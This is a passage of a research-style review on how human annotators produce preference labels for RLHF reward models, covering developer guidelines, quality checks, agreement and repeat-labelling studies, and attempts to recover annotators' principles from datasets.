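In the final evaluations of the finished models, annotators worked under this priority order: "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." The more helpful output could still win, but only if it met three conditions:

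1. It was much more helpful than the other.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task was not in a high-stakes area, such as medical or legal advice.

This is a lexicographic rule with thresholds, and it can produce cycles. Suppose answers A, B and C score 9, 8 and 7 for truthfulness and 2, 5 and 8 for helpfulness. If three points count as "much more helpful" and one point as "slightly less truthful", then B beats A and C beats B. But C is two points less truthful than A, so A beats C. OpenAI's annotators had to put all the outputs for a prompt into one ranking, which cannot contain a cycle, so anyone who met such a trio had to break the rule for at least one pair.

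A separate test of offensive language had a stricter rule. Annotators ranked several continuations of a sentence and, if all were plausible, had to "prioritize differences in toxicity in your rankings, rather than differences in continuity". A continuation that was slightly more plausible but slightly more toxic than another had to be ranked below it. However, the instructions equate "plausible" with a continuity score of 2, on a scale from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7 (excellent). An annotator who wanted to apply the rule exactly would have had to guess where the threshold was.

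All nineteen annotators who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. The instructions also left room for holistic judgment. Annotators could settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive, and the researchers told them to use their best judgment.

These rules governed the evaluation. When annotators labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to do the opposite and put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the Great Fire example, the fuller answer with the wrong date would win under the training order, but under the evaluation order it would win only if the annotator thought it was *much* more helpful. It's unclear whether calling helpfulness "most important" meant that the other criteria only broke ties or just that helpfulness carried the most weight.

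### Anthropic's looser brief

Anthropic took a different approach to the HH-RLHF data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They picked workers who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, and did not filter them by agreement with anyone's labels. They hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

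At the time of selection, though, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. If one of them always picked the longer answer, that person would have labelled thousands of examples by that rule.

The detailed instructions asked workers for their "overall judgment" but also limited it with lines that work as vetoes. In one example, the assistant quotes an exact flight price that it could not have known, and the comment on it is "Never reward such behavior!" Another line reads "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!"

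Workers were supposed to click near the middle of the scale if both answers had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then left out every comparison with the weakest available preference, so many pairs of bad answers were probably never used to train the reward model. Those are the pairs that could show which of two falsehoods is worse. OpenAI also dropped ties from its training data, so both projects discarded useful information about which answers are close in quality.

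Annotators did not always apply the written vetoes. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead web links, which are among the easiest lies to expose. The researchers had asked workers to check specific claims but did not expect them to do much checking. Their fitted model also scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US elections much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. People had written both answers, so the pair was unlike the training data, which may explain the mistake. Instructions are good evidence of what a developer asked for, but they can't show what annotators did.

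On the helpfulness data, the gaps between fitted scores predicted very accurately how often workers chose the higher-scoring answer. This is consistent with the noisy-choice model, but it doesn't show that workers chose that way, because rules can also generate such frequencies. Tversky's elimination by aspects, a rule-based model of choice, does so when options share no aspects.

### Apple's leaked guidelines

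A more recent document comes from Apple. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises a leaked 170-page manual, dated 27 January 2025, for people who rate a digital assistant's answers. Raters score each answer on instruction-following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction, then compare two answers. Several of the requirements are rules in the strict sense:

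| What raters must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Penalise or reject a harmful answer, however helpful or accurate it is | Veto |
| Rank truthful, safe answers above misleading or harmful ones, however well written | Lexicographic |
| Tolerate small deviations from a requested length, such as 5% | Threshold |
| Withhold the top satisfaction rating from an answer that is not fully truthful, is too wordy or ignores instructions | Veto on the top rating |

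Software enforces the last of these. If a rater gives the top rating to an answer with a recorded flaw, the tool shows an error and rejects the submission. A rater who still thinks the answer deserves the top rating can submit it only by changing the other ratings, for instance by marking a partly truthful answer as truthful.

Annotators would be unlikely to guess what some of the terms mean. If a user supplies a text to work from, an answer that adds a correct fact from elsewhere counts as "not truthful". The harm categories include hate speech and fraud, but also anything related to Apple's brand, people or products. Annotators who follow these definitions are applying Apple's policy instead of their own views of truth or harm.

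The account depends on one anonymous source, and Apple had not replied to Search Engine Land's request for comment when the article appeared. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) partly supports the account by reporting that an earlier version of the guidelines had been online for some time. That version dates from September 2024, and Apple issued another in November, so the leaked version was the third in about four months.

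The rules may change much faster than that. AppleInsider relays a Politico report that Apple revised its guidelines again in March 2025 in ways that looked politically motivated. Apple and its subcontractor Transperfect, which employs about 200 annotators in Barcelona, deny any change in policy. According to Apfelpatient, a small Apple news site, Transperfect says that guidelines can change up to 70 times a year. Unless the dataset records which version applied to each label, the guideline version is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, and a reward model will average over rules that may contradict one another.

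### Time limits, reviewers and penalties

How well annotators can apply a rule depends on their time and knowledge. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a Bloomberg investigation of people who rated Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, and had only minutes for some tasks. In its guidelines, Google told them to judge some answers from what they knew or a "quick web search" and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked them to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Raters without medical training are likely to miss a dangerous mistake such as a wrong dose.

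Evidence about working conditions often comes from few people. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, a Guardian report from September 2025, relies on ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Gemini's output. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, inadequate training and loss of access to work among the problems US data workers face. Its publishers, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, campaign on these issues.

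The size of the workforce may encourage rules. OpenAI's researchers could discuss edge cases with 40 people in a chat room. Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors, according to The Nation (2025), though that figure is one person's estimate. With that many people, a written rule is probably the only practical way to give everyone the same answer.

Some contractors now write the rules themselves. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, a former journalist who found work through the data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose AI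 she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped after two days, and Mercor later cancelled it. Her next job was to rate real conversations against set criteria such as tone and instruction-following.

Katya is a pseudonym. Most of the workers in the article also feared retaliation and asked for pseudonyms. If her account is typical, the person who writes the checklist may know less about the developer's aims than OpenAI's annotators did in 2022.

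Workers can also lose their jobs for taking shortcuts. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their work on OpenAI's models for using AI to do it. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Detailed rules probably increase the temptation, since a chatbot can apply a checklist in seconds.

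### Why quality checks favour rules

Companies can check an annotator's labels against an expert's, against the same person's earlier labels, or against questions with known answers. All three checks tend to favour people who apply a rule.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first two mathematically. In its model, a label is either careful or careless. A careful label follows the preferences of the wider population, so if 90% of people would choose answer A, a careful annotator chooses A with 90% probability. A careless label is a coin flip. The company wants to know how often the annotator is careful.

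Suppose an expert also chooses A with 90% probability. A careful annotator and the expert then agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while someone flipping a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. If the population is evenly split, the careful annotator also agrees with the expert only 50% of the time, so agreement can't distinguish the two. Checking therefore takes a lot of expert time. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to separate good work from poor work with reasonable confidence. They point out that a company that could afford that much expert time could hire the experts to do the labelling.

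The model has no rule-followers, but one is easy to add. If the annotator and the expert apply the same rule without mistakes, they agree 100% of the time, even on pairs that would divide the public evenly. The rule-follower therefore scores higher than a perfectly careful annotator can in the model. If pay rises with agreement, annotators earn more by following the expert's rule than by reporting their honest preferences.

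Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same label. The check needs no expert and does not penalise people for unusual tastes. Under their model, the chance of a match is ½ + ½ × care × (1 − wavering), where care is the share of labels given carefully and wavering is the chance that a careful person guesses the second time. A fully careful annotator who wavers 20% of the time matches on 90% of pairs, while someone who always picks the longer answer matches on 100%.

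The noisy-choice model assumes that annotators waver between nearly equal answers. A bonus for consistency pays them to stop wavering, and adopting a simple rule is an easy way to do so.

The form of the bonus also matters. Annotators who get a fixed bonus for passing a check gain by reducing their effort until they only just pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far the company's result falls short of what it could achieve if it observed quality perfectly. Checking four times as many labels roughly halves this shortfall under a pass-or-fail bonus, but cuts it to about a quarter if pay rises in proportion to the measured score. Under either bonus, the company still pays for whatever the check measures.

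Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study the third check, in which the company hides questions with known answers among ordinary ones. They argue that a good golden question must have an almost certain answer and look like the rest of the task. To find such questions, they pick the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choices matched the human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

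A test with 90 annotators put hidden golden questions in some tasks and obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", in others. With both, people who answered every check correctly did better on the ordinary questions than people who missed at least one, but the difference was larger with the hidden questions. The hidden questions therefore seem good at finding careless workers.

Golden questions are much less suitable for finding rule-followers. A pair exposes a rule when the rule and overall judgment favour different answers, but such pairs rarely have an obvious winner, so they make poor golden questions. Using the existing reward model's confidence to choose the questions also risks circularity. If the model has learned to favour long answers, it may be most confident when one answer is much longer, and annotators who share that bias will pass.

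Neither paper shows how common such payments are. Liu, Cai and colleagues say that current practice relies on an honour code or cumbersome checks by experts. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT is firmer evidence, but it concerned hiring, not pay.

### Three accounts of an annotator's job

Whether these checks are a mistake depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles:

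- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If the designers think a label is wrong, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** Annotators provide independent information, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers.
- **Authority.** Annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public, much like a small legislature. Their decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

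Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence. Coyne also classifies DeepMind's Sparrow, whose annotators reported violations of specific rules, as evidence. Neither InstructGPT nor Anthropic's project fits its category perfectly. Coyne notes that Anthropic's researchers kept a Slack channel with their workers, which may have made the workers' judgment less independent. The "never reward" lines in the instructions are another reason to doubt that Anthropic was only collecting evidence.

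Rule labelling has a different value under each account, and it also matters whose rule it is:

| Role | Annotators follow the developer's rule | Annotators follow personal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Success, if the rule captures the designers' judgment | Failure, unless the rules happen to coincide |
| Evidence | Many labels may contain little more information than one | Some independent information survives if the rules differ |
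| Authority | The designers have made the decision | People have decided, however crudely |

Under extension, the company should want annotators to agree closely with the designers, and Coyne considers both golden questions and agreement scores appropriate. The remaining danger is that the rule captures only part of what the designers think. For instance, a veto on factual errors leaves out their view of which errors are worst.

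If annotators are supposed to provide evidence, having them all follow the same rule makes most of them redundant. Suppose each of 11 people has a 70% chance of correctly judging which answer is more accurate. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all apply the same rule and it is right 70% of the time, the majority will also be right only 70% of the time. A shared rule also loses evidence about preferences, since it can turn a 60–40 split in opinion into unanimity. Coyne advises against using agreement scores and golden questions when collecting evidence about preferences, because people who represent a divided population should disagree.

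An accurate enough rule can still be worth the loss of independence. One that gives the right answer 95% of the time is more accurate than the 11 independent judges. Rules about how to investigate, such as "open every link before you decide", may even improve each annotator's evidence without dictating the conclusion.

The problem under the authority account is legitimacy. If a company recruits a representative group of people and then tells them that truthfulness always outranks helpfulness, the company has already settled the question they were supposed to decide. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent" and warns that a company might use it to appear to share responsibility for its model's behaviour while keeping control. Rules that annotators choose for themselves are less of a problem, because an annotator who always rejects flattery could still count as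 having voted, just as a citizen who votes on a single issue does.

Annotators may not know which role they have. Coyne gives the example of the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which does not make clear whether annotators should apply OpenAI's standards, their own or the community's. Coyne suggests that annotators' different interpretations of their role may partly explain why they disagree so often.

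Coyne proposes replacing the single overall label with a separate label for each quality, collected from people suited to judge it. Experts could judge whether a dose is correct, a representative group could decide how a chatbot should handle political controversy, and the company could choose the chatbot's tone. Separate labels would distinguish whether an answer contains an error from whether that error should decide the comparison, two questions that a veto combines. But Coyne concedes that someone must still decide how much each quality counts against the others, and says this could be the designers, people with relevant evidence or representatives of the public.

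## What agreement and repeated labels reveal

Developers mostly judge labels by how often different annotators agree. Less often, they measure how often one annotator gives the same item the same label twice. Together, the two rates can separate stable choices from guesses, but they can't show whether a stable choice came from a rule.

### What each kind of annotator would produce

The numbers in this table are invented, based on the assumptions that careful annotators slip on 3% of pairs, that two people with different rules or values favour the same answer on 60% of pairs, and that on close pairs each person picks the better answer 73% of the time.

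| How annotators choose | Two annotators agree | One annotator repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|
| All apply the same rule | 94% | 94% |
| All weigh the same values, on clear pairs | 94% | 94% |
| Each applies a personal rule | 59% | 94% |
| Each weighs different values, on pairs clear to them | 59% | 94% |
| All weigh the same values, on close pairs | 61% | 61% |
| All guess | 50% | 50% |

If two annotators share a rule and each follows it 97% of the time, they agree when both follow it or both slip, which happens 0.97² + 0.03² = 94% of the time. Annotators who weigh everything and share the same values produce the same agreement rate if the pairs are clear. A team with sound judgment and a team whose rule is to pick the longer answer could therefore both agree 94% of the time.

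*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) explains what repeated labels add. Suppose 50 of 100 people choose answer A. Everyone may have tossed a coin, half may always choose A and half always B, or everyone may have seen a tie but had to choose. If each person labels the pair once, anonymously, the data are identical in all three cases, and no analysis can tell them apart. If the same people label the pair again, nobody changes their answer in the second case, while people change theirs half the time in the other two. A "no preference" button then separates the coin-tossers from the people who saw a tie.

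Their general result uses each person's leaning, which ranges from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, is half the variance of these leanings. In the table, this difference is zero when people share a rule and 35 percentage points when they follow personal rules or weigh different values. It therefore measures lasting differences between people, whatever causes them.

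### Agreement in preference datasets

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people make the same choice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) report this rate for short texts and summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports it for InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues report it for Anthropic's conversations. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, first chose the five features they thought most important for each request. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts.

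| Data | Whose choices | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2019 | Researchers and hired labellers | 38% |
| Summaries, 2019 | Researchers and hired labellers | 46% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labellers outside the training team | 77.3% |
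| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |
| RMB helpfulness, 2024 | Annotators with each other | 70% |
| RMB harmlessness, 2024 | Annotators with each other | 86% |
| MultiPref, reanalysed 2026 | Two experts on the same pair | 49.9% |

These rates are hard to compare. The 2019 labellers picked the best of four texts, so guessing would have given 25% agreement. MultiPref let annotators declare a tie, which makes an exact match less likely. Difficulty also matters, since agreement on the 2020 summaries ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the labeller and the comparison. Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, and Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had not screened its annotators for agreement. But InstructGPT's outside labellers, who were not screened either, agreed with each other more than its training team did.

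Agreement of 63% could mean that each annotator picks the better answer about 75% of the time on every pair. It could also mean that annotators apply a shared veto without error on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. RMB's higher figure for harmlessness is ambiguous in the same way, because annotators may share a veto on harmful answers or the harmful answers may be easy to spot.

Newer datasets often report much higher agreement, but they measure it after removing disagreement. They use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a vendor had at least two people review each annotation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from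 −3 to 3 with no zero. They then kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.

That filter can produce high agreement even from random labels. If three annotators chose among the six options at random, it would discard 72% of the pairs, and the labels on the remaining pairs would have a weighted kappa of 0.83. Real annotators are surely not guessing, but the share of pairs the filter removes would be better evidence of this than the kappa of the pairs it keeps. With the disputed pairs included, *Diverging Preferences* reports agreement of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.

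Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was zero, because chance alone would have produced the same agreement.

The vendor that hires the annotators may matter too. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one vendor mostly called an answer "better", while those from another gave more verdicts near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give strong verdicts. The second vendor's annotators also worked on different prompts, which may have produced answers closer in quality.

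Averages can hide disagreement between annotators. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, yet both groups ranked MultiPref's six chatbots in the same order. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of its labels. This shows that the pooled preferences are stable, but it doesn't show whether any one person's are. Because a reward model learns from individual pairs, the labels it learns from can be unreliable even when the average is stable.

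### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs were disputed, not counting those where no annotator had a strong preference. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a dispute can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
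|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

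The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from differing tastes rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They inferred each cause from the text of the answers, and chatbot answers to the same question often differ in length even when annotators agree. Without the same count for undisputed pairs, the table cannot show that length causes disputes. It also cannot distinguish an annotator who gives brevity a little extra weight from one who always picks the shorter answer.

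The study also tested whether reward models can identify disputed pairs. If disagreement comes from noise around a shared score, disputed answers should have similar scores. The researchers therefore measured how often a disputed pair had a smaller score gap than an undisputed one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 44% to 49% for their Bradley-Terry models, even when trained on every label rather than only the majority verdict. It was 49% and 40% for two larger public reward models. Models that also predict how much opinions of an answer will vary did better, at 58% to 65%.

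The reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. We would expect this if annotators had different but stable standards. But the Bradley-Terry models correctly predicted annotators' choices only about two-thirds of the time, so their scores may have been too crude to show which answers were close.

Other checks on whether disagreement shrinks as the difference in value grows give mixed results. Jha sorted MultiPref's pairs by how much the two chatbots differed in overall quality. The majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed on 48% of pairs in the most closely matched third and 51% in the most widely separated third. This is weak evidence against noisy choice, because a chatbot that is better overall can still give the worse answer to a particular question.

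*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports contrary evidence from HelpSteer3. When the other annotators of a pair favoured the same answer, the strength of their preference correlated at about 0.30 with whether the remaining annotator agreed. Part of this correlation is probably an artefact of the dataset's filter. The filter keeps three labels with one on the opposite side only if all three say "slightly better", so stronger preferences in the remaining data automatically come with agreement.

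### The same person, asked twice

Direct evidence on repeatability is scarce. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity in meaning, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was only 0.33. This pattern resembles the table's rows for annotators with different but stable standards, though judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer.

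*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their preference judgments. Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then compared them again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". Anyone applying a strict, simple rule should have been far more consistent. The noisy-choice model predicts that stronger preferences will be repeated more often, as they were here, but the difference could easily be chance in a sample this small. The participants were also ordinary users judging which answers they would like to receive, with no guidelines to apply.

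Changing the labeling format can also change annotators' choices. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students per pair. The students rated each answer alone from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers side by side. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

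Two students agreed exactly on the preferred answer, or on a tie, in 59% of paired choices and in 54% of preferences derived from the ratings. The kappas, 0.40 and 0.38, were almost equal, so paired choices had no clear advantage. (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did find better agreement with paired choices, for expert judgments of aesthetics. When rating, some of its annotators gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others 81%.)

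More surprisingly, a student's paired choice matched their own ratings in only 60% of cases, about as often as two different students agreed. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but students reversed their preference in about 12% of cases. The disputed pairs in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. Students may have compared feature by feature only when they saw both answers, as Tversky would have predicted, or they may have wavered. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not repeat either format, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

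### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest instead that many odd labels express no stable preference. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings out of 100, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the identical answer to the identical prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. They selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the sample shows that such swings occur but not how often.

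PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, gives a better idea of how often people rate the same request differently. It included three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. People's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Both requests would count as harmful under a rule against helping with sabotage, although someone applying that rule could still have missed one if they didn't understand the technical language.

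The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. This is why removing the most inconsistent people flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts. But rule labelling could produce the same pattern, because someone who gives 100 to anything that sounds dangerous will be both harsh and very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people improves reward models.

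Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Language models classified the explanations for the other 182:

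- 42 praised something in the answer that the person had rejected.
- 69 described the answer that the person had really chosen.
- 71 were too vague to match to either.

A missed swap is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it may seem, because the swap came after the choice and nobody had to choose again. In 69 cases, people apparently remembered what they had liked without noticing that it was missing from the page. Missed swaps are stronger evidence against the idea that people consciously apply vetoes, because someone who has just rejected an answer for a factual error should notice when the page presents it as their choice. But many pairs may have contained no error that anyone saw.

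The experiment weakens written explanations as evidence of how people choose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1% of annotators' written reasons mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The guidelines may have worked, or annotators may have known which reasons fit the guidelines.

Wu also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing 16% of them halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for a small model, and reversing 33% did so for a larger one. Yet in the small model, reversing 10% lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. This fits the Bradley-Terry formula, in which random errors shrink the score gaps but mostly don't change which answer scores higher.

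Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. A personal rule that people use only to settle close calls, such as "if in doubt, take the longer answer", would affect just the small-gap pairs, where reversed labels did more harm.

In a last test, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. The answers picked by the model trained with half the labels reversed scored no better than random ones under the model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

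However, the two halves of Wu's study measure different things. People missed 91% of the swaps, but that isn't an error rate for labels, because the recorded label was still the one the annotator chose. The study also reversed labels at random, which models guessing, whereas rule-followers go wrong in the same direction every time, so collecting more labels doesn't average out their errors.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that most annotators apply strict rules to every comparison. They provide little evidence against annotators using rules for only some pairs, switching between rules, or following guideline rules, which hardly any of the repeated tasks included.

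### A design that could tell them apart

The first requirement is repeated labels from the same people. They should see some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order and with a "no preference" option, and the dataset should record who gave each label. Researchers also need many more repeats than they have usually collected. With 75 repeats, a measured rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes about 930 repeats, and more if a few people supply most of them.

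To separate rules from weighing, a developer would also need edited pairs of answers. In the Great Fire example, answer A dates the outbreak a day late. Editors could keep that error and improve the rest of the answer over three successive versions. An annotator who weighs everything might choose those versions 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, while one who vetoes errors would choose each about 3% of the time. Editors could then vary the error, from a wrong day to a wrong century. An annotator with a veto would reject both equally often. One who gives accuracy an enormous weight could look like one with a veto in the first test, but the second might reveal the difference.

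Leaving the rule out of the guidelines for a random subset of annotators would show whether it came from the developer. If those annotators don't apply the supposed veto, it was a guideline rule. If they still apply it, they probably held it before they read any guidelines.

Records of how people read could also help. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared answers whose text stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. Agreement was lower when people read for longer and moved between sections more, which suggests hesitation. People also tended to skip the ends of answers. Someone applying a veto might stop reading at the first error, but someone in a hurry might also stop early, and only the edited pairs would distinguish the two.

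Existing datasets mostly lack these features. Jha points out that in PRISM no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2's original release combines the ratings without saying who gave them. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical method for separating noise from lasting disagreement, but it requires knowing each annotator's subpopulation, and personal rules may not match those groups. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts and written reasons for 44% of its comparisons. That is enough to find pairs people disagree on, and adding repeats and edited versions of those pairs would be a cheap first step.

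## Rules recovered from preference datasets and from the reward models trained on them

Few datasets contain the repeated labels and edited answers that would show how an annotator chose, so some researchers try to infer the rules from ordinary labels. For each candidate principle, such as "prefer the more polite answer", they have a language model judge which answer in each pair the principle favours. Then they check which principles predict the annotators' choices.

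A principle's coverage is the share of pairs in which it favours one of the answers, and its accuracy is how often annotators chose that answer in those pairs. If a principle favours an answer in 400 of 1,000 pairs and matches the label in 300 of the 400, its coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 75%. That accuracy could mean that all annotators give the principle some weight, or that half follow it as a strict rule and the other half ignore it.

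### Twenty-one principles in two safety datasets

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, applied 21 principles to 2,354 pairs of responses from the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. The principles, which include "be helpful", "reject cruelty", "protect free speech" and "avoid professional advice", came from a project that involved the public in writing rules for a chatbot. GPT-4o judged every pair on each principle separately and could answer that neither response followed it better.

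A pair of answers shows consensus if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. It shows conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. In both datasets, 80–85% of pairs showed consensus or indifference, and the rest showed conflict.

In one example where the rules conflicted, a user with no work experience wanted help inventing some for a résumé. One answer offered to fix the résumé, and GPT-4o judged it more helpful and less threatening. The annotator chose the other answer, which asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. GPT-4o judged that this answer was better at avoiding professional advice and serving the common good.

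Where the principles agreed, human labels contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Anthropic's annotators never saw the 21 principles, and a "consensus" may consist of one principle that favors one response and 20 that favor neither. People also disagree with one another about as often. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers chose different answers about 37% of the time.

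PKU's annotators also labelled helpfulness and safety separately, and opposed the consensus in 20.0% of cases for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. The safety labels follow a known rule: a response that poses no risk in any of 19 harm categories always ranks above one that is unsafe in any of them. Labels like these would make a good test for methods that recover rules, because researchers could check whether a method finds the known rule.

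### Which principle wins a conflict

For any two principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often annotators sided with each one when the two favored different answers. If "reject cruelty" and "be helpful" conflict in 50 answer pairs and annotators choose the less cruel answer in 40, "reject cruelty" wins 80% of the time. They then gave each principle a priority weight by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of answers. A principle that won every conflict would need an infinite weight, so the researchers ranked such principles at the top without fitting them.

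In Anthropic's data, the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The lowest were being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as expected for labels about harmlessness. No principle won or lost all its conflicts, so none looked like a veto that every annotator applied. The analysis treats all the crowdworkers as one annotator, so some individuals may still have applied vetoes. The single ranking also averages over contexts, so someone who puts safety first in medical questions and helpfulness first elsewhere would appear to give both a middling priority.

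Buyl and colleagues ran the same analysis on reward models and language models. The last two columns show the share of principle pairs that each model ranked in the opposite order from the human labels. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs.

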